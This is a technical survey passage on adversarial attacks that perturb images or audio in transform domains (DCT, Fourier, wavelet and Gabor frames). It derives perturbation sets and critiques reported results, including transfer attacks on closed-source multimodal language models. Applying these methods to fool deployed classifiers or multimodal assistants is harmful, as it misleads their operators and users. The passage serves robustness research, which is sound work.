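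In *Adversarial Robustness Across Representation Spaces*, Awasthi, Yu and colleagues (2020) report CIFAR-10 results that agree with this. They trained networks in four ways and ran ℓ2 PGD against each, once on pixels and once on DCT coefficients, with a budget of 0.1 both times. The average accuracies under the two attacks never differed by more than 0.15 percentage points. On MNIST, however, accuracy was up to 13 points higher under the DCT attack. Clipping probably explains the gap. Most MNIST pixels are pure black or white, so many changes push them out of range. The DCT attack clipped the image only at the end, which removed changes that had already used part of the attack's budget.

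An ℓ∞ ball does depend on the basis. Take an image of two pixels and rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees:

$$u_1 = \frac{\delta_1 + \delta_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{\delta_2 - \delta_1}{\sqrt2}.$$

Apart from a sign, these are the Haar coefficients of the pair. Limiting the change in each pixel to $\varepsilon$ gives a square with sides parallel to the pixel axes. Limiting each coefficient to $\varepsilon$ instead gives the same square rotated by 45°, which is the diamond $|\delta_1| + |\delta_2| \le \sqrt2\,\varepsilon$ in pixel coordinates. An attacker can brighten both pixels by $\varepsilon$ under the pixel limit but not under the coefficient limit, because $u_1$ would be $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$. The coefficient limit allows a change of $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$ to one pixel alone, which exceeds the pixel limit. The two squares share about 83% of their area.

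In $n$ dimensions the factor $\sqrt2$ can grow to $\sqrt n$, which is 32 for one colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image. Brightening the whole channel by 8/255 changes only one DCT coefficient, by 32 × 8/255, or about 1. Limiting each coefficient's change to 8/255 would therefore allow a uniform brightening of only 0.25/255. But a change to one pixel spreads evenly over all 1,024 Fourier coefficients, so the same limit on each of those lets the attacker turn a pixel from black to white.

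Which limit gives the stronger attack depends on the gradient $g$ of the model's loss, even though the two ℓ∞ balls have equal volume. For a small budget, the best perturbation raises the loss by about $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$ under the pixel limit and $\varepsilon\|Og\|_1$ under the coefficient limit, where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. In the two-pixel example, $g = (1, 1)$ gives an increase of $2\varepsilon$ under the pixel limit and $1.41\varepsilon$ under the coefficient limit, while $g = (1, 0)$ gives $\varepsilon$ and $1.41\varepsilon$. The vectors $g$ and $Og$ have the same Euclidean length, and for a given length the sum is largest when all entries have equal size. A coefficient limit therefore helps the attacker most when the gradient is spread over many coefficients.

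Unequal weights also break the invariance of the ℓ2 ball. The set $u_1^2 + 4u_2^2 \le \varepsilon^2$ is an ellipse whose long axis runs along the direction in which both pixels change together.

*T-MLA* (2025), an attack on neural networks that compress images, changes wavelet coefficients nonlinearly, because the wavelet transform is linear and adding noise to the coefficients is therefore equivalent to adding noise to the pixels. This equivalence holds for each perturbation, but an attacker who adds noise linearly still gets a different set of allowed perturbations by limiting the noise in the coefficients instead of in the pixels.

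### Limiting the coefficients

To attack DCT coefficients, Awasthi and colleagues put two fixed linear layers in front of the network, a DCT followed by its inverse. With no perturbation the layers cancel, and the network's output stays the same. The attack inserts its perturbation between them, so ordinary backpropagation supplies the gradient $Og$. It looks for

$$\max_{\|z - Ox\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, O^T z, y),$$

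where $z$ is the attacked image's list of coefficients. Under an ℓ∞ limit, each step adds $\gamma\,\mathrm{sign}(Og)$ to $z$ and then clips every coefficient to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. After the last step, the attack applies the inverse DCT and clips the pixels to valid values. In the evaluations, it took 40 steps of size $2.5\varepsilon/40$.

On CIFAR-10, Awasthi and colleagues used the same ℓ∞ budget for pixels and for coefficients, 0.06 or about 15/255. As the rotation example shows, the same budget allows a different set of perturbations in each basis. Their sample images looked unchanged, but some pixels differed from the originals by much more than 0.03, which researchers commonly treat as the limit for imperceptible changes. In their tests, adversarial training in one basis gave poor protection against attacks in the other.

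Another argument for limiting DCT coefficients comes from human vision. *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (2020) argues that a perturbation must be small in the DCT basis to go unnoticed. On CIFAR-10, perturbations with large DCT coefficients were visible even when no pixel changed by more than 0.09. But using the same limit for every frequency is a crude model of human vision, because people are less likely to notice errors in high-frequency coefficients than in low-frequency ones. JPEG rounds high-frequency coefficients more coarsely for this reason.

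The Fourier-ℓ∞ attack limits the magnitude of each Fourier coefficient of the perturbation $\delta$, and the limit can differ between frequencies. In *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) derived the attack from a theory of which perturbations certain linear classifiers withstand best. A linear classifier gives an image $x$ the score $w \cdot x$, whose sign determines the class. If every Fourier coefficient of $\delta$ has magnitude at most $\varepsilon$, then $\delta$ can shift the score by at most $\varepsilon\|\mathcal F(w)\|_1$, where $\mathcal F$ is the Fourier transform scaled to preserve length. Among classifiers that separate the training data with a fixed margin, the one with the smallest $\|\mathcal F(w)\|_1$ therefore tolerates the largest $\varepsilon$. Gunasekar and colleagues had already proved that gradient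 descent on a two-layer linear convolutional network converges to that classifier, so these networks become as robust as possible to Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbations without any adversarial training.

Fourier coefficients are complex numbers, so each has a magnitude and a phase, and the phase determines where the wave's crests fall. With $\hat g = \mathcal F(g)$, the best step within the limit is

$$\delta = \mathcal F^{-1}(\hat\delta), \qquad \hat\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g_i}{|\hat g_i|}.$$

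The step gives every wave its full permitted magnitude and the phase that raises the loss fastest. For example, a gradient coefficient of $3 + 4i$ gives a step of $\varepsilon(0.6 + 0.8i)$. The result is a real image because coefficients at opposite frequencies are complex conjugates. The projection shrinks any coefficient larger than $\varepsilon$ to magnitude $\varepsilon$ and keeps its phase. To give frequencies different limits, the attacker replaces $\varepsilon$ with a table of values, where a value of zero excludes a frequency.

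Deep networks fall outside the theory, and Faghri and colleagues found them easy to fool. On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, the unrestricted attack and a high-frequency version succeeded with a limit of 8/255 per coefficient, whereas a low-frequency version needed 50/255. Part of that difference may arise because a narrow low-frequency band contains few coefficients, so a limit on each one keeps the perturbation's total length small. The researchers also tested about 25 models from RobustBench, most of them adversarially trained, and accuracy was close to zero at 20/255. They describe perturbations of that size as perceptually small, but one that changes all 3,072 coefficients by 20/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 4.3, more than eight times the customary ℓ2 budget. The loss of accuracy is therefore less surprising than it may seem from the per-coefficient limit alone.

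### Letting only some frequencies change

*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that the frequencies in adversarial perturbations depend on the dataset, challenging the long-held view that these perturbations are mostly high-frequency noise. Band-limited attacks allow a direct test. Let $M$ be a mask that keeps the chosen coefficients and sets the others to zero, and let $P = O^T M O$ be the filter that applies it to an image. The attacker may use only perturbations with $P\delta = \delta$. Under an ℓ2 limit, PGD stays in the band by using $Pg$ in place of $g$. A pixel ℓ∞ limit is harder to handle because the usual sign step can move the perturbation outside the band.

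In Fourier PGD (F-PGD), from *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024) compute the gradient $g$ at the current image, take its Fourier transform, delete the unwanted frequencies and transform back to get the filtered gradient $Pg$. They then take a step of $\gamma\,\mathrm{sign}(Pg)$ and clip to the pixel limit. They point out that the sign and clip operations move part of the perturbation into frequencies that the mask had excluded. For example, the sign of a sine wave is a square wave, which has about 19% of its energy at higher multiples of the original frequency.

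The variant F-PGD-L omits both operations and instead rescales the filtered gradient so that the mean absolute change per step is $\gamma$. With $T$ steps of $\gamma = \varepsilon/T$, the mean absolute change over the image cannot exceed $\varepsilon$. The perturbation stays exactly within its frequency band, but single pixels can change by more than $\varepsilon$.

In experiments on ImageNet, a standard network with 73.2% clean accuracy kept 17.5% under F-PGD restricted to frequencies below 15, but only 3.0% when the attack used the band from 75 to 90. Zhang and colleagues conclude that low-frequency features are more robust. However, the bands are rings around the centre of a two-dimensional spectrum, so although they have the same width, the outer one contains 11 times as many frequencies and gives the attacker more freedom. Forcing a network to rely on low frequencies did not make it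 robust, which is harder to explain by the number of frequencies. A network retrained on images that contained only frequencies below 15 reached 58.6% accuracy on such images, and F-PGD in the same band lowered this to 0.3%.

A newer test suggests that models are vulnerable to both low- and high-frequency perturbations. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) applied band-limited PGD to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. On 400 samples with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the attack succeeded 79.0% of the time when limited to low frequencies and 82.25% when limited to high ones. With so few samples, the difference could easily be due to chance.

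*WaveTransform* (Anshumaan, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) restricts the attack to wavelet subbands instead of Fourier frequencies. It splits the image into four subbands: a blurred copy (LL) and the horizontal (LH), vertical (HL) and diagonal (HH) detail. Each step adds 0.05 times the sign of the gradient to every coefficient in the chosen subbands, rebuilds the image, and clips each pixel to within 8/255 of its original value. The attack runs for 20 steps from each of up to 20 random starting points and stops at the first success. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of networks of the time under this attack.

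| Subbands attacked | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 94.38 | 87.88 | 75.29 |
| LL | 3.11 | 59.04 | 0.01 |
| LH | 7.10 | 78.51 | 0.01 |
| HL | 6.56 | 72.73 | 0.01 |
| HH | 13.77 | 80.56 | 0.54 |
| LH, HL and HH | 1.03 | 70.04 | 0.01 |
| All four | 0.16 | 58.36 | 0.01 |

The blurred copy was the most damaging single subband on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, but on the colour datasets almost any subband was enough. The rows show which subbands the attack took its steps in, but the final perturbation could extend beyond them. Each run started from random noise on all pixels, which affects all four subbands, and clipping a noisy image can spread a change from one subband to another. Clipping also began early. With Haar wavelets, the most effective type in these tests, a step of 0.05 in one subband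 changes every pixel by 0.025, or 6.4/255, so two steps in the same direction exceed the limit.

WaveTransform was no stronger than ordinary pixel PGD, which reduced the same CIFAR-10 network to 0.06% accuracy with a budget of 0.03. One would expect this, because every WaveTransform perturbation also lies in the pixel ball of 8/255, so standard adversarial training already covers it. A ResNet-50 trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues kept 60.81% accuracy under WaveTransform, down from 87.03% on clean images. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' own network, which has a different architecture, was much lower under ordinary PGD.

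### Filtering the image inside the gradient

A masked-input attack shows the source model a filtered version of the attacked image. Kouni and colleagues write the general form, in the notation used here, as

$$g^k = \nabla_\delta L\big(\theta,\; O^T\mathrm{mask}(O(x + \delta^k)),\; y\big),$$

followed by the usual PGD step and projection in pixel space. The mask may delete coefficients, rescale them at random or alter them nonlinearly. Most attacks of this kind aim at transfer: a perturbation that works on many filtered versions of an image may depend less on the details of one source model.

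Recent versions adapt the filter to newer architectures. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization* (2025) targets vision transformers, which it finds rely more on middle and low frequencies. Each iteration adds Gaussian noise to the image, takes the DCT of the result, amplifies the highest-energy regions of the spectrum, and inverts the transform before computing the gradient.

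*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) applies the transform inside the network. The attack targets commercial models that accept both images and text and whose parameters are secret. It applies a DCT to the source model's patch embeddings, the vectors that represent small squares of the image, and compares their high-frequency components with those of a target picture. On 1,000 image pairs, a version with only this change succeeded 54.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.5% for FOA-Attack, an earlier method that groups the embeddings into clusters. Another method, M-Attack-V2, had already reached 50.0%, so the DCT may account for only part of the improvement over FOA-Attack.

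### Which problem do these attacks solve?

Kouni and colleagues object that masked-input attacks insert the transform into the gradient without deriving this step from an optimisation problem, so the resulting perturbation need not be the best one in any set defined by the transform. They add that these attacks limit the perturbation with a pixel norm, which does not account for the geometry of the transform used to construct it.

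The objection to the limit is the stronger of the two. If the mask is a fixed filter $P$, the chain rule gives $g^k = P\,\nabla L(\theta, P(x + \delta^k), y)$, with the inner gradient taken at the filtered image. The attack is then ordinary gradient ascent on a well-defined quantity, the loss on the filtered image. With random masks, it increases the average of that loss over the masks. But the attacker submits the unfiltered image $x + \delta$, so the loss on that image decides whether the attack succeeds, and nothing in the problem bounds the perturbation's coefficients. Kouni and colleagues accept that these attacks often work well, but object that the success remains unexplained.

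They also place Fourier PGD in this group, although its equations differ from the template. Zhang and colleagues filter the gradient after computing it at the unfiltered image, so the attack follows the true loss. A related objection still applies. The best step that stays in the band and changes no pixel by more than $\gamma$ is the solution of

$$\max_v\; g \cdot v \quad \text{subject to} \quad Pv = v, \quad \|v\|_\infty \le \gamma,$$

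and $\gamma\,\mathrm{sign}(Pg)$ generally violates the first constraint.

The objection does not apply to coefficient-limited attacks. Awasthi and colleagues explicitly state the maximisation over DCT coefficients and project onto its constraint set. Faghri and colleagues derive both the steepest step and the projection for the Fourier-ℓ∞ ball. The only mismatch is the final clipping to valid pixel values, which pixel attacks and the Gabor-frame attack also need. Kouni and colleagues cite neither paper. The exceptions they acknowledge are attacks on face-forgery detectors and object detectors, which they consider too application-specific.

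Two earlier attacks had therefore already matched the limit to the transform before 2026. Both use orthogonal transforms, so they can project onto the limit by shrinking each coefficient separately. In a redundant frame, shrinking coefficients separately can produce a list of coefficients that is not the transform of any input.

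## Perturbation sets built from an overcomplete transform

An attacker who works with a frame therefore has to decide what a limit on the coefficients means. One option is to allow every perturbation whose own coefficients are small. Another is to allow every perturbation that can be built from some list of small coefficients. These give the analysis set and the synthesis set:

$$\mathcal A_p(\varepsilon) = \{\delta : \|\Psi\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\}, \qquad \mathcal S_p(\varepsilon) = \{\Psi^+c : \|c\|_p \le \varepsilon\},$$

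where $p$ names the norm that measures the coefficients. In an orthonormal basis only one list of coefficients builds a given $\delta$, namely $\Psi\delta$, so the two sets are the same. In a frame many lists build $\delta$, and the synthesis set admits $\delta$ if any one of them is small enough. The analysis set is always contained in the synthesis set, because $\Psi^+$ rebuilds each $\delta$ from $\Psi\delta$.

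### Two hexagons

The three unit vectors of the Mercedes-Benz frame show how the sets come apart. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and an ℓ∞ limit, the analysis set contains the points of the plane that satisfy

$$|\delta_2| \le 1, \qquad \left|\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\delta_1 - \tfrac12\delta_2\right| \le 1, \qquad \left|\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\delta_1 + \tfrac12\delta_2\right| \le 1.$$

Each condition is a strip perpendicular to one frame vector. The strips overlap in a regular hexagon with a flat top and bottom and corners at the far left and right.

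The synthesis set with an ℓ1 limit is a smaller hexagon, rotated by 30 degrees. With an ℓ1 limit of 1, the attacker can change one coefficient by ±1, which produces $\pm\tfrac23\psi_i$, or divide the change among several coefficients, which produces points in between. The six points $\pm\tfrac23\psi_i$ are therefore the corners, and one of them is at the top.

That comparison changes both the norm and the construction. To separate the two, the table gives the largest perturbation each set allows in two directions.

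| Set, with $\varepsilon = 1$ | Along a frame vector | 30° away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis, ℓ∞ | 1.000 | 1.155 |
| Synthesis, ℓ∞ | 1.333 | 1.155 |
| Analysis, ℓ1 | 0.500 | 0.577 |
| Synthesis, ℓ1 | 0.667 | 0.577 |
| Analysis or synthesis, ℓ2 | 0.816 | 0.816 |

Under either ℓ1 or ℓ∞, the analysis set extends least far along the frame vectors, and the synthesis set extends farthest there. For example, $\delta = (0, \tfrac43)$ has the analysis coefficients $(\tfrac43, -\tfrac23, -\tfrac23)$, and the first exceeds the ℓ∞ limit, so $\delta$ is outside the analysis set. It is still in the synthesis set, because subtracting $\tfrac13$ from each coefficient gives $(1, -1, -1)$, which is within the limit and builds the same $\delta$. An attacker who wants perturbations that resemble the frame's patterns should generally prefer a synthesis set.

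Adding vectors to a frame can shrink an analysis set with an ℓ∞ limit but never enlarge it, since each new vector adds a constraint. If the frame includes the pixel basis, the analysis set lies inside the pixel ball of the same $\varepsilon$. For a two-pixel image, if the frame combines the pixel basis with its 45-degree rotation, the analysis set is the octagon where the squares allowed by each basis overlap.

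Kouni and colleagues use an analysis set, in which a list of coefficients $w$ is admissible if it equals $\Psi\delta$ for some $\delta$ and its weighted ℓ2 norm is small enough.

### With a tight frame and an ℓ2 limit, nothing changes

Let $\Psi$ be a tight frame with bound $A$. Its frame operator is $A$ times the identity, so

$$\|\Psi\delta\|_2^2 = \delta^*\Psi^*\Psi\delta = A\|\delta\|_2^2, \qquad \mathcal A_2(\varepsilon) = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon/\sqrt A\}.$$

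The analysis set is an ordinary ℓ2 ball, regardless of what the patterns look like or how many there are. The synthesis set is the same ball, because $\Psi\delta$ has the smallest Euclidean length of all the lists that build $\delta$. If $\Psi\delta$ is outside the limit, every other list is too. This comparison of lengths also holds for frames that are not tight. PGD also takes the same steps as it would on pixels.

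Redundancy by itself therefore only rescales the attacker's budget. One level of the undecimated Haar transform has $A = 2$, so a coefficient budget of 0.5 is a pixel ℓ2 budget of about 0.35. An attack on such coefficients would look weaker than pixel PGD at the same nominal $\varepsilon$ only because its ball is smaller in pixel space.

If a frame-based ℓ2 attack finds perturbations that ordinary ℓ2 PGD misses, the cause must be unequal frame bounds, weights, a different norm, a limit on the number of coefficients, or the optimiser's path, rather than redundancy itself.

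**Unequal frame bounds** turn the ball into an ellipsoid. Its axes follow the eigenvectors of the frame operator, and an eigenvalue $\mu$ gives a half-length of $\varepsilon/\sqrt\mu$. Adding a second copy of $\psi_1$ to the Mercedes-Benz frame gives eigenvalues of 3/2 horizontally and 5/2 vertically, so the half-lengths are $0.82\varepsilon$ and $0.63\varepsilon$. The extra vertical vector therefore tightens the limit on vertical perturbations. In general, the ellipsoid is longest in the direction where the frame responds least, although describing an attack as aligned with the frame's patterns might suggest the opposite.

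The frame bounds limit how much this can matter. Kouni and colleagues prove a lemma for converting perturbation budgets between the two domains. In the unweighted ℓ2 case, a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ has coefficients of length at most $\sqrt B\,\varepsilon$, and coefficients of length $\varepsilon$ come from a perturbation of length at most $\varepsilon/\sqrt A$. The longest axis of the ellipsoid is therefore $\sqrt{B/A}$ times the shortest.

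Doubling the weight on the square of one coefficient gives the same analysis set as adding a second copy of its frame vector. Weighting also makes the analysis and synthesis sets differ again. With a weight of 2 on $\psi_1$, the vertical half-length is $0.63\varepsilon$ in the analysis set and $0.67\varepsilon$ in the synthesis set.

Many weighted ℓ2 sets still don't need a frame to describe them. Suppose the frame consists of a few patterns $\psi_j$, each placed at every pixel with wrap-around at the edges, and suppose the weight $w_j$ depends on the pattern but not on its position. The squared coefficients of one pattern then add up to a weighted sum over Fourier frequencies $f$, and the whole norm becomes

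$$\sum_f m(f)\,|\hat\delta(f)|^2, \qquad m(f) = \sum_j w_j\,|\hat\psi_j(f)|^2,$$

where $\hat\delta$ is the length-preserving Fourier transform of $\delta$ and $\hat\psi_j$ the unscaled transform of the pattern. An attacker could get exactly the same set by putting the weights $m(f)$ on an ordinary Fourier transform. In the one-level undecimated Haar transform, weighting the squared differences four times as heavily as the squared sums gives $m$ a value of 2 for uniform brightening and 8 for an alternating light–dark pattern. The attacker can make the brightening twice as large as the alternation. However, the set has no notion of where in the image a perturbation falls. For that, the weights must vary with position, for example with the contents of the image, or the norm must not be ℓ2.

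**Limiting the number of nonzero coefficients** rather than their size makes the gap between analysis and synthesis especially wide. With a limit of one in the Mercedes-Benz frame, the synthesis set is three lines, because one coefficient can build any multiple of a frame vector. The analysis set contains only the zero perturbation, because any two frame vectors span the plane and a nonzero perturbation can be orthogonal to at most one of them. Sparse attacks in redundant transforms are therefore naturally synthesis attacks.

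**The path of the optimiser** can change the result even if the perturbation set stays the same. Suppose an attacker writes $\delta = \Psi^+c$ and follows the gradient with respect to $c$, but keeps the usual pixel limit. A step then moves the image in the direction

$$\Psi^+(\Psi^+)^*g = (\Psi^*\Psi)^{-1}g.$$

In a tight frame, this is parallel to $g$. Otherwise it amplifies the directions in which the frame responds weakly, and PGD may reach a different local maximum of the loss after a fixed number of steps.

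### Searching the sets

The choice between analysis and synthesis also determines how hard the attack is to compute. A synthesis attack can store $c$ instead of $\delta$. Under an ℓ∞ limit, it adds $\gamma\,\mathrm{sign}((\Psi^+)^*g)$ to $c$, clips each entry to $\pm\varepsilon$ and applies $\Psi^+$ to get $\delta$. Under an ℓ1 limit, the best step changes only the coefficient with the largest gradient entry, which adds one pattern to the image.

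The same clipping fails for an analysis set. The earlier perturbation $\delta = (0, \tfrac43)$ has coefficients $(\tfrac43, -\tfrac23, -\tfrac23)$. With a limit of 1, clipping gives $(1, -\tfrac23, -\tfrac23)$, but no perturbation has these coefficients. Applying $\Psi^+$ returns a perturbation whose first coefficient is $\tfrac{10}{9}$, still above the limit. Repeating the procedure shrinks the excess by a factor of three each time, and in this example it converges to the nearest allowed point. In general, it converges to a point in the set, but not necessarily the nearest one.

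Finding the best step is also harder under an ℓ∞ analysis limit, because it requires solving a linear program with two inequalities for every coefficient. A 224 × 224 colour ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, so with curvelets of redundancy 7.2 each step would involve about 2.2 million inequalities. Under an ℓ2 limit, the best step comes from solving one linear system, which may be part of the appeal of ellipsoids.

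### Gabor noise

The best-known attacks with Gabor patterns avoid the problem by putting no limit on the coefficients. Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, borrowed a technique that computer graphics uses to generate textures. It starts from a Gabor kernel, a striped patch that fades out from its centre:

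$$g(x,y) = e^{-\pi\sigma^2(x^2+y^2)}\cos\!\left[\tfrac{2\pi}{\lambda}(x\cos\omega + y\sin\omega)\right].$$

Here $\sigma$ controls the size of the patch, $\lambda$ the spacing of the stripes and $\omega$ their direction. The attack scatters copies of the kernel at random points and adds them up. A fourth parameter, $\xi$, sets how many directions to mix, from one to twelve. After evening out the contrast, the attack clips the texture to an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255 and adds it to the image.

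Every copy of the Gabor kernel has the same weight, so the synthesis has only four adjustable numbers. The resulting patterns all lie in the ordinary pixel ball, and the kernel gives an attacker a short list of candidates within that ball to try without knowing the model's gradient.

Co and colleagues generated 1,000 textures with random parameters and tested them on 5,000 ImageNet validation images. For comparison, they also tested 10,000 patterns of random noise, which changed every value by exactly plus or minus 16/255, and 1,000 textures of Perlin noise, a cloud-like pattern that they turned into wavy bands. For each type of pattern, the table gives the percentage of images that the network misclassified with at least one pattern of that type. These percentages include images that the network misclassified without any added pattern.

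| Network | Gabor noise | Perlin noise | Random noise | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 97.7 | 98.3 | 57.1 | 29.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 96.2 | 96.3 | 55.7 | 25.9 |
| Inception v3 | 89.2 | 93.6 | 46.8 | 22.3 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 81.1 | 87.0 | 38.7 | 20.1 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 with ensemble adversarial training | 72.7 | 79.4 | 37.5 | 20.1 |

Ensemble adversarial training trains a network on perturbations computed on other networks. It helped only a little against Gabor noise, which still fooled the network on roughly two thirds of the images it had classified correctly. But the attacker had 1,000 attempts per image, and the perturbation limit was 16/255, four times the 4/255 now customary for ImageNet.

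A universal perturbation, a single texture added to every image, did less damage. On Inception v3, the median Gabor texture produced an error rate of 49.1% and the best one 61.8%, compared with 27.0% for random noise. Textures with widely spaced stripes tended to cause more errors, and the correlation between spacing and error rate reached 0.90 on the adversarially trained network. Co and colleagues suggest that this network's training perturbations were mostly high-frequency.

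The search needs few queries because it has only four parameters. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results of past queries and uses it to choose the next parameters to try. Using Inception v3's class probabilities, it found a successful Gabor texture for 78.3% of the correctly classified images, after 9.8 queries on average. Bandits, a black-box attack that searches a far larger space, succeeded on 73.6% with up to 1,000 queries per image and on 96.9% with up to 10,000. Restricting the search to this small family of textures therefore saves queries but misses some perturbations that a broader search finds.

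A follow-up paper, *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise* (Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2019), lowered the limit to 12/255 and used stripes in one direction only. It measured how often a texture changed the network's prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct. The median texture did so on 55.5% of images for VGG-19, 46.8% for ResNet-50 and 34.9% for Inception v3, compared with medians of 21.0%, 25.8% and 13.2% for random noise. Sensitivity varied widely between images. On Inception v3, a quarter of them changed label under at most 0.3% of the textures, and another quarter under at least 65.6%.

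Co and colleagues note that the early layers of convolutional networks learn filters resembling Gabor kernels, and hypothesise that Gabor noise exploits these filters. But Perlin noise, which contains no Gabor kernels, did better on all five networks, which suggests that the noise doesn't need to match the filters closely. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense*, report still stronger attacks with Simplex noise, a variant of Perlin noise, and Worley noise, which looks like a pattern of cells. Sensitivity to strong, regular textures in general would explain all of these results.

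None of these attacks adjusts the weights of individual kernels. A later test suite, ImageNet-UA, includes a Gabor attack that uses the model's gradient to adjust these weights.

### Continuous wavelets on audio

*A Zeroth-Order Block Coordinate Descent Algorithm for Huge-Scale Black-Box Optimization* (Cai, Lou and colleagues, 2021) uses the most redundant transform of any of these attacks, a continuous wavelet transform applied to speech. Cai, Lou and colleagues wanted a very large problem to test an optimisation method on, and a redundant transform easily provides one. A one-second clip has 16,000 samples, and analysing it at 111 frequencies gives 1,776,000 coefficients.

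Their attack is a sparse synthesis attack. In the notation used here, it looks for

$$\min_c\; F\big(\Psi^+(\Psi x + c)\big) + \kappa\|c\|_0,$$

where $F$ is low when the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants, $\|c\|_0$ counts the nonzero entries of $c$ and $\kappa$ sets the price of each one. Nothing requires $c$ to be the transform of a perturbation.

The attacker sees only the classifier's output probabilities and has to estimate the gradient from queries. Estimating 1.8 million entries one at a time would be hopeless, so the method assumes that few of them matter:

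1. It divides the coefficients at random into blocks of 295 and picks one block.
2. It changes the whole block slightly in 52 random patterns of plus and minus, and records how $F$ responds to each.
3. It finds a gradient with at most nine nonzero entries that best explains the responses.
4. It takes a step against that gradient and picks another block.

The target was a five-layer network that recognises one-word commands such as "yes" and "left", with 94.46% accuracy on clean clips. The attack made it output a chosen wrong word in 97.9% of cases, after 7,073 queries on average. At 52 queries per step, that is about 136 steps, which could have changed at most about 1,200 of the 1.8 million coefficients.

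Cai and colleagues compare the perturbation's peak with the clip's and report an average of −6.32 decibels, so the perturbation's peak was about half the clip's. (Their printed formula has the opposite sign to their tables.) They describe a slight hiss over a word that listeners can easily make out. An earlier attack with full access to the model was much quieter, at about −30 decibels, or 3% of the clip's peak.

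They also ran the method directly on the sound samples, this time accepting any wrong answer:

| Domain | Success | Perturbation peak relative to the clip | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound samples | 100% | +1.56 dB (120%) | 894 |
| Wavelet coefficients, step size 0.05 | 100% | −7.12 dB (44%) | 2,502 |
| Wavelet coefficients, step size 0.02 | 99.9% | −13.89 dB (20%) | 3,452 |

Cai and colleagues' comparison does not clearly support their conclusion that attacking in the wavelet domain is much more effective. They did not cap the loudness, so the outcome depended on how far each step moved the sound. Reducing the wavelet step from 0.05 to 0.02 halved the peak. Step sizes in the two domains are also not comparable, because $\Psi^+$ discards the part of $c$ that corresponds to no sound. In a tight frame of redundancy 111, that part would be over 99% of the squared length of a random change.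 The attack on the samples used a step of 0.01, and with smaller steps it might also have been quieter and needed more queries.

Their image experiments contain an accidental test of redundancy. They attacked Inception v3 using an ordinary wavelet transform, but with long filters and mirrored image borders, which raised the number of coefficients from 268,203 to 676,353, a redundancy of about 2.5. They also ran the same attack with borders that wrap around, which adds no coefficients. The redundant version produced an average ℓ2 distortion of 14.1, compared with 21.0 without redundancy, but it succeeded on 92% of images instead of 95% and needed 2,131 queries instead of 1,677. The redundant version also took smaller effective steps, since each block was a smaller share of the coefficients, and this would produce the same pattern. The difference in how the transforms treat image borders may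 also have contributed.

### Short-time Fourier, dual-tree, shearlet and curvelet attacks

As of December 2026, no published attack appears to limit a perturbation's coefficients in curvelets, shearlets or dual-tree wavelets, or to build perturbations out of them. Curvelets have been used in defences, for instance in an iris-recognition system that reconstructs each image before a neural network extracts its features. Kouni and colleagues expect their approach to extend to other structured transforms but leave this to future work.

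Speech attacks based on auditory masking come close to using an analysis set for the short-time Fourier transform. A loud sound makes quieter sounds near it in time and pitch inaudible, and these attacks penalise any part of the perturbation's spectrogram that rises above the level the original recording would mask. In effect, the recording sets a separate limit for each coefficient. These limits vary with position, so they can shape a perturbation in ways that fixed Fourier weights cannot. The match to an analysis set is not exact, because the penalty discourages perturbations that exceed the limits but does not rule them out.

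Recent wavelet attacks on images mostly use transforms without redundancy. *Adversarial Example Generation Method Based on Wavelet Transform* (2026) trains a network to produce perturbations for CIFAR-10 images. Like the speech attacks, it uses the transform to define a penalty rather than a perturbation set. The training loss penalises differences between the original and attacked images in each of the four ordinary wavelet subbands, with twice as much weight on the subband that holds a blurred copy of the image as on each detail subband. The paper reports average gains of 1.26% in attack success against defended models and 2.7% in transfer.

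A curvelet attack with a plain ℓ2 limit would be pointless because curvelets form a tight frame with $A = 1$, so the attack would search exactly the ordinary ℓ2 ball at the same budget. Weighting the scales differently would mostly reproduce a weighted Fourier attack. An ℓ1 limit on the synthesis coefficients looks more promising, since it would build the perturbation from a few long, thin strokes, and nobody seems to have measured how well adversarially trained models resist such perturbations.

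## The Gabor-frame attack, step by step

Kouni and colleagues use an ℓ2 limit, but they apply it to the coefficients of a Gabor frame that is not tight, and they give each coefficient its own weight. Either choice can stretch the usual ball into an ellipsoid. Their attack is PGD constrained to that ellipsoid. It differs from standard ℓ2 PGD only in one matrix, which the attacker computes once from the frame and reuses for every image.

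### From coefficients to an ellipsoid

The attack starts from the coefficients $z = \Psi x$ of the clean image and adds a list of changes $w$ to them. The attacker looks for

$$\max_w\; L(\theta, \Psi^+(z + w), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w = \Psi\delta \text{ for some } \delta, \quad \|w\|_D \le \varepsilon.$$

The first condition rules out lists that do not correspond to any perturbation. The second uses a weighted norm, $\|w\|_D^2 = w^*Dw = d_1|w_1|^2 + \dots + d_N|w_N|^2$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of positive weights.

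The first condition also removes the frame from the loss. Because $\Psi^+\Psi$ is the identity on signals, $\Psi^+(z+w) = \Psi^+\Psi(x+\delta) = x + \delta$. Substituting $w = \Psi\delta$ into the norm gives

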